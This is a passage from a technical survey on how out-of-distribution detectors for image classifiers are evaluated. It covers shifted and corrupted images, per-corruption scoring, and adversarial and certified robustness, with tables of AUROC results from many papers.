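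SEM's advantage was much smaller with CIFAR-10 as ID data. On near-OOD data, its full-spectrum AUROC was 75.7%, compared with 71.6% for MSP and 65.9% for energy. At a threshold that accepts 95% of all ID images, however, SEM wrongly accepted 86.8% of near-OOD images, compared with 82.7% for energy. SEM also fine-tunes the classifier, which may explain part of its lead over MSP.

### Training with altered images

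Zhang and colleagues got their best full-spectrum result on near-OOD data by combining SHE with AugMix training. The table gives results for seven training recipes on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy is the share of clean and shifted ID images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP, near-OOD | GradNorm, near-OOD | SHE, near-OOD | SHE, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.35 | 60.79 | 62.70 | 61.21 | 83.04 |
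| StyleAugment | 55.44 | 62.09 | 65.27 | 66.64 | 82.64 |
| RandAugment | 55.57 | 61.36 | 63.27 | 64.41 | 76.68 |
| AugMix | 57.46 | 63.14 | 67.10 | 69.66 | 83.06 |
| DeepAugment | 57.82 | 63.51 | 65.66 | 68.27 | 78.85 |
| PixMix | 57.27 | 62.51 | 61.07 | 65.02 | 77.03 |
| RegMixup | 55.55 | 61.32 | 61.86 | 64.71 | 81.23 |

AugMix with SHE reaches 69.66%, which is 8.9 points above MSP on the standard network and 3.5 points above MOS. AugMix alone improves MSP by 2.4 points, so SHE's gain over MSP on the AugMix network is 6.5 points, compared with 0.42 points with standard training. SHE beats MSP with all seven recipes.

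Far-OOD detection does not improve in the same way. AugMix leaves SHE's result almost unchanged, and the other recipes lower it, by as much as 6.4 points for RandAugment. PixMix lowers GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC from 83.49% to 70.00%. Users of SHE or GradNorm who mainly expect inputs very unlike the training classes would gain little from any of these recipes.

Training on altered images can also make a test too easy if the test uses the same alterations, so the tester should compare the alterations used in training with those in the test. Khazaie and colleagues object more generally that nobody can train on every alteration that preserves an image's class. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a benchmark of images of the Earth's surface, found that training on altered images helped only with certain shifts.

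### Newer detectors and larger models

Detectors built on models pretrained with captioned images still do worse on corrupted and restyled images. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-based detectors on each source of ID images separately. Every method did best on ordinary ImageNet images, followed by ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. AUROC was more than 20% lower on ImageNet-C than on ordinary images. CoOp and NegPrompt, two detectors that adapt CLIP with a few training images, lost noticeably more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2. The paper concludes that this adaptation makes them more dependent on the look of the training data.

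Among post-hoc methods that reshape activations, ASH keeps its advantage on shifted images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested its own method and comparable ones on full-spectrum ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. ASH-S performed best, and the new method was about level with the others. But ASH-S did worse than random scores on many of the classifiers in Müller and Hein's tests, so its full-spectrum result also needs checking on the classifier the user will deploy.

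Other recent methods change what the detector learns from. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses artificial outliers and reports strong results on all three kinds of shifted images in the ImageNet-200 benchmark. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) is designed for data that changes over time. Its goal is to keep recognising cars in fog or snow while flagging a bear, which is not among the training classes.

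Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, let the detector adapt while it is in use. Their method, DART, processes images in batches and keeps two reference points in the feature space, one for ID images and one for OOD images. It uses MSP to sort the first batch into two groups and takes each group's average features as a reference point. For later batches, the OOD score is

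S = d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD)

where d_ID and d_OOD are an image's distances to the two points. An image at distance 2 from the ID point and 6 from the OOD point scores 0.25. DART then sorts the batch by these scores and moves each reference point part of the way towards its group's new average. If fog shifts the features of all images, the reference points follow. DART also averages scores from several layers, because blur and noise affect different layers.

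On ImageNet benchmarks with the most severe corruptions, DART's AUROC was at least 9.0 points higher than that of the compared methods, and on clean images it was at least 5.1 points higher. The test corrupted both the ID and OOD images, so these are not full-spectrum results. For example, it compares a foggy dog with a foggy sheep, while full-spectrum testing compares a foggy dog with a clear sheep. The test matches the images a camera takes in bad weather, but a camera that runs in all weathers can produce both comparisons.

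DART also has more information than MSP, which scores each image on its own. In the main tests, half of every batch was OOD, so DART had plenty of OOD images for its second reference point. Judging DART for a wildlife survey where one photograph in a hundred shows a new species would require results at that frequency.

### When a corrupted image should be rejected

One objection to full-spectrum testing is that some corrupted images should be rejected. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) goes further and treats ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 as out-of-distribution data to detect.

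Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting shifted images. A person sorting animals would not call a blurred dog unknown, and a detector that rejects shifted images wastes the classifier's ability to label them correctly. The second reason applies only where the classifier has that ability. Applying the pooling rule to accuracy gives (95 × 54.35 − 45 × 76.18) / 50 = 34.7%, so the standard ResNet-50 mislabels about two thirds of the shifted images. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of these mislabeled images. Such a detector suits a survey looking for new species, but not a service that shows labels directly to the public.

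The objection is only a partial defence of the detectors, because they also reject many shifted images that the classifier labels correctly. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted the ID images that it also flagged even though the classifier had labelled them correctly.

| Detector | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
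| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

MSP and the maximum logit perform almost equally on clean images, but on ImageNet-R the maximum logit rejects 16.8 percentage points more of the correct predictions than MSP does. These rejections are errors whether the goal is to detect new classes or classification failures.

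A tester can settle most of the disagreement by first sorting the shifted images by whether people can still name the object. If they can, the image belongs in the full-spectrum test, even if the classifier mislabels it. It also belongs in a failure-detection test, where the detector should flag it if the classifier's label is wrong. If people can't name the object, the original label is no longer useful, and the tester should leave the image out or put it in a separate group of unreadable images that the detector should flag.

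Results for each severity show where acceptance stops being reasonable. Zhang and colleagues' sample has 2,000 corrupted images per severity, enough to measure a rejection rate to within about two percentage points. But each combination of corruption type and severity has only about 133 images, which widens the margin to more than eight points. Measuring precisely how a detector handles heavy fog therefore requires a larger sample of foggy images.

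## Testing with corruptions that should be detected

A full-spectrum test counts it as an error when a detector flags a blurred photograph of a dog. But a technician who maintains a wildlife survey's cameras may want the detector to flag blurred photographs, because a run of them can mean that water has got into a camera's housing.

### When a corrupted image is a proper target

Some faults matter even when they don't cause classification errors, such as a failing camera that needs repair. The industrial images in *ICONIC-444* show objects in free fall past a scanner, where changes in speed and position cause slight motion blur and uneven lighting, and dust occasionally builds up. An operator would want to know when these faults become frequent, so the target is shift detection. If a corruption matters only because it causes classification errors, the target is failure detection.

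Testers can't judge from the severity level alone how much harm a corruption will do. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced BROAD, a benchmark that covers corruptions, new classes and three other kinds of shift. Its ResNet-50 correctly labelled 74.2% of clean ImageNet images but, at severity 5, 55.6% of brightened images and only 5.7% of those with Gaussian noise. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

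### Scoring each type and severity separately

The tester starts with one classifier and one set of clean images, and applies a single corruption at a single severity to every image. The tester then computes OOD scores for both versions and calculates AUROC, treating the corrupted images as OOD. Because both groups contain the same photographs, only the corruption can separate their scores. The tester repeats this for every corruption type and severity. Each result should include the classifier's accuracy and the share of images flagged at a threshold fixed on clean images. With 1,000 images per combination, that share is accurate to about three percentage points.

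The mean over all types can hide a serious gap. In this made-up example, two detectors monitor the classifier of cats, dogs and horses.

| Corruption | Classifier accuracy (%) | AUROC, detector A (%) | AUROC, detector B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 35 | 99 | 90 |
| Low contrast | 65 | 98 | 88 |
| Fog | 60 | 97 | 86 |
| Compression | 70 | 96 | 84 |
| Blur | 30 | 50 | 82 |
| Mean | 52 | 88 | 86 |
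| Standard deviation of AUROC | – | 19.0 | 2.8 |

A has the better mean but can't detect blurred images, which the classifier gets wrong 70% of the time. The standard deviation indicates a problem, but only the separate rows show that the problem is blur. A's lead also depends on blur making up only a fifth of the corrupted images. If blur's share rose above about 25%, with the other four types still equally common, B would have the higher pooled AUROC.

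In shift detection, a detector with a higher AUROC than another on every corruption type also has a higher AUROC on any mix of those types, by the pooling rule. This doesn't hold for failure detection, because the correctly labelled and mislabelled images both come from the corrupted data. Suppose a detector ranks errors perfectly within fog and within noise, but gives every noisy image a higher error score than every foggy one. It then ranks correctly labelled noisy images as more likely to be errors than mislabelled foggy ones. If both types are equally common and half of each is mislabelled, its pooled AUROC is 75%. A second detector that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, both within and across types, would have a higher pooled AUROC despite a lower AUROC on each type.

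Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals among four confidence scores on one ResNet-50. They grouped ImageNet-C into four corruption families and found 15 comparisons in which one score won in every family. All 15 winners kept their lead on held-out images under every possible mix of the families. When they treated each of the 15 corruption types as its own group, one score won in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of these comparisons kept the same winner under every mix, three were unresolved, and one reversed by at least five AUROC points. The guarantees apply only to new mixtures of the tested corruptions.

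Each severity level needs its own row for a similar reason. *Vmem-φ* (2026) tests a detector for spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses, and a lighter version of it. On spatial dropout, in which parts of the input go missing, the full detector has an AUROC of 98.7% at severity 5 and the lighter one has 92.6%. At severity 3, the full detector still reaches 96.2%, but the lighter one falls to chance. Across six corruption types, the full detector averages 88.1% at severity 5 but reaches only 56.8% on one of them, reversed signal polarity.

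### Feature Space Singularity on ImageNet-C

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a detector on 16 corruption types at five levels, 80 sets in all. In an untrained network, the features of all images lie close to one point. Training moves the features of the training images away from it, and moves other images less the less they resemble the training data. The detector estimates the starting point F* as the average feature vector of random noise images. With the sign reversed so that higher means more likely OOD, the score for one layer is

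S(x) = −‖h(x) − F*‖

and the full method combines several layers. With a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, every method in the comparison detected corruption better as its level rose. The new detector had the highest mean AUROC at every level and varied much less between types than its rivals, which included MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance.

Huang and colleagues plot the mean and quartiles at each level, which shows the spread but not which type of corruption a detector misses. The comparison also favours methods with settings to tune. They fitted the layer weights on validation images that included OOD data, and did the same for the Mahalanobis distance, whereas MSP has nothing to fit. The results therefore show how well the detector finds corruptions when examples are available in advance, but a technician waiting for an unknown fault has no such examples.

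### Whether the best detector for new classes is best on corruptions

BROAD's detectors score new classes and corruptions with the same classifier, so results on the two can be compared directly. The new classes come from iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, and the corruptions are four types from ImageNet-C at severity 5. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50. DICE computes the energy score using only the most important weights of the last layer.

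| Detector | New classes | Blur | Noise | Snow | Brightness | Mean of the four corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.3 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 87.6 | 70.3 | 86.7 |
| Energy | 73.8 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 75.8 | 91.1 |
| DICE | 74.5 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 76.2 | 91.4 |
| ViM | 81.6 | 83.9 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 63.5 | 46.4 | 98.3 | 88.7 | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 72.7 | 92.9 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 74.0 | 89.4 |
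| Classifier accuracy | – | 15.0 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 55.6 | 23.0 |

ViM is the best of the 17 individual detectors on new classes but only 13th on corruptions, where DICE comes first. ViM's gain over MSP shrinks from 14.3 points on new classes to 0.3 on corruptions, and on blur it scores ten points below MSP. The Mahalanobis distance on the first block detects noise almost perfectly and blur not at all, a gap that its mean score hides.

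ViM leads on new classes largely because of ImageNet-O, whose images were selected in a way that puts MSP at a disadvantage. Without that dataset, ReAct would rank first on new classes, but it ranks fifth on corruptions.

With a vision transformer, too, the best detector on new classes is not the best on corruptions. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance is best on new classes, with 97.4%, but reaches 83.3% on corruptions. Averaging the distance over all layers gives the best result on corruptions, 95.6% against 78.6% for MSP, but is 1.4 points worse than MSP on new classes. Across the 17 detectors, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.55 for the ResNet-50 and 0.30 for the transformer, so new-class results are a poor guide to choosing a corruption detector.

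Guille-Escuret and colleagues repeated the corruption test using only corrupted images that the classifier got wrong, comparing them with clean images it got right. The detectors kept a similar order, and they suggest that users may not have to choose between finding shifts and finding errors. The test's design makes a similar order likely, because a detector that responds only to corruption does well in both versions. On the ResNet-50, the maximum logit scored 96.8% and MSP 95.9%. When Yang and colleagues required detectors to accept the ImageNet-C images that the classifier got right, and to flag the ones it got wrong along with new classes, MSP scored 80.8% and the maximum logit 76.9%. A test of failure detection should therefore include corrupted images that the classifier gets right.

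Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, build that distinction into the score itself:

S(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here f is the probability of the predicted class, and its gradient ∇f shows how changes to the image affect that probability. ∇log p, which a diffusion model estimates, points towards more typical images, and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. The score averages zero on training data. Its average on shifted data depends on how closely the shift aligns with directions that affect the classifier's output. In a test on handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image changed neither the average score nor the accuracy, while rotating it raised the score and lowered the accuracy.

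They also tested the score on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruption types to CIFAR-10 images. These are AUROCs with a ResNet-18.

| Corruption | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 69.5 | 72.1 | 80.2 | 58.4 | 68.5 |
| Fog | 62.2 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 61.7 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 63.4 | 65.1 | 44.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
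| Impulse noise | 70.2 | 73.1 | 47.8 | 72.3 | 68.1 |
| Brightness | 53.2 | 53.9 | 49.3 | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| Mean of all 19 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 61.9 |
| Lowest of all 19 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 43.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |

ODIN has the worst mean of these five detectors but is by far the best on contrast. TASTE beats MSP on 13 of the 19 types, by 0.7 points on average. Energy beats MSP on 17. It also has the highest mean AUROC of the ten detectors in the paper, both on corruptions and on images from five other datasets. This is a narrow counterexample to the BROAD result, since ASH trails energy by only 0.1 points on corruptions and 0.2 on the other datasets.

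The AUROCs are much lower than in BROAD, probably in part because CIFAR-10-C includes mild corruptions. The paper gives one number per corruption type, covering all severities, so a detector that catches only dense fog could score the same as one that catches all fog moderately well.

A user who needs to detect both new classes and corruptions can combine detectors. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to several detectors' scores on correctly labelled clean images, so that an unusual combination of scores counts as suspicious even if each score is ordinary. With the ResNet-50, their fast version reached 79.2% on new classes and 91.6% on corruptions, compared with 67.3% and 86.7% for MSP. It adds about a fifth to the computing time and doesn't distinguish new classes from corruptions when it flags an image.

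### What untrained networks detect

A detector could flag corrupted images because of what the network learned from ordinary photographs, or because their pixel patterns affect any network of the same design, trained or not. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about which images are ordinary, so a sound detector should have an AUROC near 50% on every dataset.

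The detectors passed on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged severe blur as OOD and scored severe noise and ImageNet-R as more in-distribution than clean photographs. At least part of the response to corruption can therefore arise without training.

A likely reason is that convolutional filters, even with random weights, respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Heavy blur removes these differences, for example by turning a row of pixels that alternates between 10 and 50 into an even 30, while noise adds new ones. Blur would then produce weaker activations and smaller logits, so images would look more OOD under the maximum logit and energy scores. Noise would have the opposite effect.

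The same effect could explain why the first-block Mahalanobis distance misses blur in BROAD, since that detector tends to score short feature vectors as in-distribution. In a trained vision transformer, feature length alone can be enough to detect lost detail. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting images averaged over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels by their short feature vectors.

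Training clearly changes how noisy images are scored. With BROAD's trained ResNet-50, MSP and energy detect them with AUROCs of 94.9% and 97.9%, whereas untrained networks score them as familiar. Blur shifts the scores of trained and untrained networks in the same direction, so a high AUROC on blurred images is weaker evidence that the detector uses anything the classifier has learnt.

A tester can repeat the corruption test on untrained copies of the classifier and add a simple measure of image sharpness as a baseline alongside MSP. The technician may not care where the sensitivity comes from, but if the sharpness measure detects wet lenses equally well, the survey doesn't need the more complicated detector for that job.

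### From synthetic corruptions to real faults

Testers can control the type and severity of synthetic corruptions, but not of real faults. Huang and colleagues trained a network on celebrity photographs not marked as blurry and tested it on those marked as blurry. Their own detector still had a gain over MSP of 6.6 points, with an AUROC of 78.3% against 71.7%, and five other methods scored between 69.8% and 74.5%. No method did very well, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be unclear or that real blur is harder to detect than simulated blur.

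Another of their tests used web photographs of celebrities as ID images and video captures, generally of lower quality, as OOD images. The gain over MSP was 26.7 points, from 60.0% to 86.7%. The two collections also differ in pose and source, so the larger gain may not come from detecting poor image quality.

Detectors can also miss a natural change of source almost entirely. As a control, Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected photographs from COCO, another image collection, each showing one of 17 ImageNet classes. On the ResNet-50, MSP separated them from ImageNet photographs of the same classes with an AUROC of only 53.3%, and the best individual detector, ReAct, reached 58.7%. High AUROCs on severe synthetic corruption therefore don't imply that a detector will detect a new camera or a new way of taking pictures. A low AUROC here isn't necessarily a fault, because most users would want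 the detector to accept ordinary photographs of known objects.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly indirect. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) trained an image representation on combinations of synthetic degradations. The representation transferred well to other synthetic corruptions with different formulas and settings, but it detected light weather, especially light snow, substantially worse when training included no weather effects.

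Kozyra and Reinert tested TASTE on photographs of real manufacturing defects without training on them, and it separated defective from normal items with an AUROC of 65.3%. Its pixel-level AUROC for locating defects was 86.8% on textures and 61.2% on objects. The defects are in the products rather than the camera, and the test had no MSP baseline, so it can't show whether a gain on synthetic corruptions carries over to real ones.

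None of these studies compares a detector's gain over MSP on a real fault with its gain on a synthetic version of the same fault. The wildlife survey could make this comparison by photographing the same scenes with a dry lens and a wet one, then blurring the dry-lens photographs until the classifier's accuracy on them drops to match its accuracy on the wet-lens ones. If the detector beats MSP on the artificially blurred photographs but not on the wet-lens ones, its gain doesn't extend to the fault the technician needs to find.

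## Testing with adversarially altered inputs

An adversarial test measures how well a detector handles changes chosen to defeat it, and limits only the size of those changes. A wet lens blurs photographs in much the same way whichever detector the survey uses, but a person who wants to get a photograph past a detector can pick the change that works best against it. The AUROC of some detectors falls from above 95% on unaltered images to below 1% in this test.

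### The worst case within a bound

The usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR images a common choice is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white. A change this small leaves the true class as it was, so a new-class detector should decide as before. The test looks for the change δ that does the most harm. For an OOD image, that is the one giving the lowest OOD score, and for an ID image, the highest. If both kinds of image are altered,

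worst-case AUROC = P( min S(x_OOD + δ) > max S(x_ID + δ) )

Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, and that each value moves up or down by ε at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far as it would if only one value changed. In the worst case, all the effects add up and the score moves 3,072 times as far. Real scores aren't weighted sums, but the example shows why a test that averages over random corruptions is a poor guide to the worst case.

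This test matters mainly to users whose inputs adversaries might alter. A service that labels pictures uploaded by strangers may have many adversaries, while a wildlife survey that controls its own cameras has few.

### How far detectors fall

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) ran the worst-case test on ordinary and defended detectors, with attacks aimed at each detector's own score. The attacks were bounded at 8/255, and AUROCs are averaged over eight OOD datasets. The first two rows use an undefended vision transformer. Adversarial training trains a classifier on altered ID images, and the last three methods also train on outliers.

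| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered | CIFAR-100, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, MSP | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 | 8.5 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 | 12.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 | 55.3 |

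The Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by two points on unaltered images. It leads by 32 points when only the OOD images are altered but trails by 31 when only the ID images are, so whether it beats MSP depends on which images the attacker alters. When both are altered, only ATD does better than chance, and only barely on CIFAR-100.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio repeated the test at several perturbation bounds in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026). They used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and altered either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution inputs, but not both at once. Their defence, ROSS, is added to an existing detection score.

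| Detector | ID altered: 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | OOD altered: 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 72.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| ROSS with MSP | 77.7 | 69.7 | 52.3 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| ROSS with energy | 78.0 | 71.5 | 57.0 | 80.6 | 70.0 | 51.2 |

Energy's small lead over MSP at 2/255 again holds on only one side. In the last column, ROSS scores almost 50 points higher than MSP, but MSP's ranking there is almost completely reversed, and ROSS is only slightly better than chance. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, every version of ROSS stayed below 50%.

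### Training with altered outliers

Adversarial training on ID images alone never exposes the network to OOD images, so ALOE adds outliers to the training data. It alters both kinds of image as harmfully as the bound allows, then trains the network to give the ID images their true labels and to assign equal probability to every class for the outliers. Its original tests used a bound of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained and tested it at 8/255, and the first table shows their results.

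ATD, their own method, trains a separate network to tell ID features from OOD features. It learns from altered ID images, altered outliers (photographs of food) and artificial OOD features from a generator. The most important factor is that the features come from an already adversarially trained classifier. When both ID and OOD images were altered, the AUROC was 2.9% with features from an ordinary classifier, and 51.1% with robust features but no adversarial training of the separate network.

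Neither ATD nor ALOE is guaranteed to withstand attacks other than those tested. Both also do worse than ATOM on unaltered images, where ATD scores 94.3%, four points lower, and ALOE scores 84.3%, 14 points lower. ATD also classifies images less accurately. Its classifier labelled 84.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly while its detector was under attack, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 labels about 95% of unaltered ones correctly, though the attack may explain part of that gap.

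### Certified bounds

A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. The AUROC measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC. Certification gives a lower limit by calculating how far any permitted change to the input could move the detector's score.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced a method called GOOD, which starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out the possible range of every unit, layer by layer. A unit with weights 2 and −1, whose inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3, must produce a value between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer this gives an upper limit u_kl on the difference between the logits of classes k and l, and so a limit on confidence:

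p_k ≤ 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl), with u_kk = 0

With three classes and every other limit at 0.5, no permitted change can raise the confidence above about 45%. GOOD trains the network to keep these limits low around outlier images. The ranges widen from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, the resulting limits can be orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary training loss, so GOOD has to train with a gentler version of the loss.

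*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduced ProoD, which combines a classifier with a separate network that estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution. Only the separate network is certified. Suppose its estimate can't exceed 20% for any small alteration of an image, and the combined system spreads the remaining 80% evenly over ten classes. The system's confidence then can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, whatever the classifier outputs, so the classifier needs no certified training.

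Both guarantees apply to OOD images altered within the chosen bound. They don't prevent an attacker from making an ID image look OOD. A low cap on an OOD image's confidence is also useful only if ordinary ID images score well above it.

### Defences from 2024 to 2026

ROSS needs no retraining. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the median m of their confidence scores and the typical deviation d from that median. If t is the median score that 95% of ID validation images exceed, then

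S = −[ min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + λ/d) ]

With t = 0.6, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.05, an image with stable scores (d = 0.05) gets −1.2, and one with unstable scores (d = 0.25) gets −0.96. The higher value marks the second image as more likely to be OOD, because the method assumes that scores vary more around OOD images than around ID ones.

The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, but detection on unaltered images gets worse. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, ROSS with MSP averages 84.5%, while plain MSP reaches 88.0% in OpenOOD v1.5 with what appear to be the same networks. The amount of noise controls the trade-off. With a version based on an entropy score, Stoica and colleagues measured these AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

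| Standard deviation of the noise | Unaltered | OOD altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

Other defences retrain the network without collecting outliers. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) generates artificial OOD features and trains the network so that ID and OOD features each settle at stable points, from which a small disturbance should not dislodge them. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) presents SaGD, which combines adversarial training with an optimiser that avoids sharp minima of the loss, and scores images with KNN. The paper reports an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 95.8% on unaltered images and at least 93.0% under each of five attacks at 8/255. If accurate, these results are far better than those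 of any other defence here.

### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC is 87.3% on unaltered images and slightly higher under four of the five attacks. Leaving the image unchanged is always one of the options in a search for the worst change, so the worst-case AUROC can't exceed the ordinary one. Those four attacks evidently didn't find the worst case. SaGD may still be robust, but these figures can't show that it is.

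The same paper tested ATOM on CIFAR-100 and found that its AUROC fell only from 79.3% to 78.5% under a standard attack at 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, using the same bound, found that it fell from 92.5% to 8.5%. The two studies used different OOD sets and evidently different versions of ATOM, but neither difference seems likely to explain the gap.

A common weakness of these tests is that they attack the classifier but not the detector. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, had an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 81.3% under attacks designed to change the label and 54.4% under attacks designed to change the OOD score. Another common weakness is that the attack searches too little for damaging inputs. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defended detector of industrial defects with a perturbation size of 8/255. Its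 AUROC on the MVTec-AD images was 97.7% without an attack, 78.2% under a quick attack and 67.1% under one that took every part of the defence into account. On a second dataset, VisA, AUROC was slightly higher under the fully informed attack (62.5%) than under a standard one (61.8%), so a paper should try several attacks and report the lowest result.

Attacks designed for ROSS left its AUROC about three points higher than attacks on the underlying score did. Stoica and colleagues reasonably report the lower figures and argue that the added noise makes the search in the ROSS-specific attacks less precise. But those attacks use more information, so their weaker effect means they missed the worst case, which a better attack might find.

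A credible evaluation therefore states the bound and attacks the whole detector, including any random steps. It reports separate results for altered ID images, altered OOD images and both, alongside the AUROC and accuracy on unaltered images. It also shows that extending the search does not lower the result further and that a large enough bound defeats the detector. Images altered to attack other models provide another check, because they should lower the result less than a direct attack does. ATD met this expectation, with an AUROC of at least 86.5% on such images and 69.3% under direct attack. To support a claimed gain over MSP, an evaluation needs to attack both detectors with equal strength, aiming each attack at that detector's own score.

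### TASTE and attacks on the classifier

Kozyra and Reinert tested whether a detector flags images altered to fool the classifier, a task closer to failure detection than to new-class detection. They measured AUROC for telling attacked CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones, using three standard attacks.

| Attack and bound | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
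| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 50.5 | 65.4 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 15.6 | 16.8 | 72.1 | 86.1 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 43.3 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 63.4 | 49.5 |

TASTE has the highest average of the ten detectors across all ten attack settings, at 61.4%, compared with 59.8% for ReAct and 35.8% for MSP. Its advantage comes from the stronger attacks. In four settings, it performs below chance and worse than MSP. MSP does worst when an attack makes the classifier very confident in a wrong label, because the altered image then scores as more familiar than an ordinary photograph.

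On ImageNet-1K, a version of TASTE that combines the responses of many classes averages 77.4%, compared with 67.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 25.4% for MSP. SCOPED, which also uses a diffusion model, reaches 78.7%. On ordinary OOD datasets, however, this version of TASTE scores 84.9%, slightly below MSP at 86.6%, and SCOPED drops to 47.9%.

None of these attacks targeted the detector, so the results don't show how TASTE would perform against an attacker who knew about it. The same limit applies to *TriScore* (2026), which describes its test as non-adaptive. Averaged over ten classifier attacks, TriScore's AUROC stayed above 62% on all four networks, while every competing method fell below that on at least one.

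### Whether robust detectors tolerate common corruptions

A detector that withstands every change of up to 8/255 in each pixel value also withstands any corruption that small, such as a faint change in brightness. Most corruptions are larger, so worst-case results within that limit don't show whether a detector withstands them. For example, noise with a standard deviation of ten brightness steps changes about 42% of pixel values by more than eight steps, and darkening a photograph by a tenth lowers a pixel value of 200 by 20.

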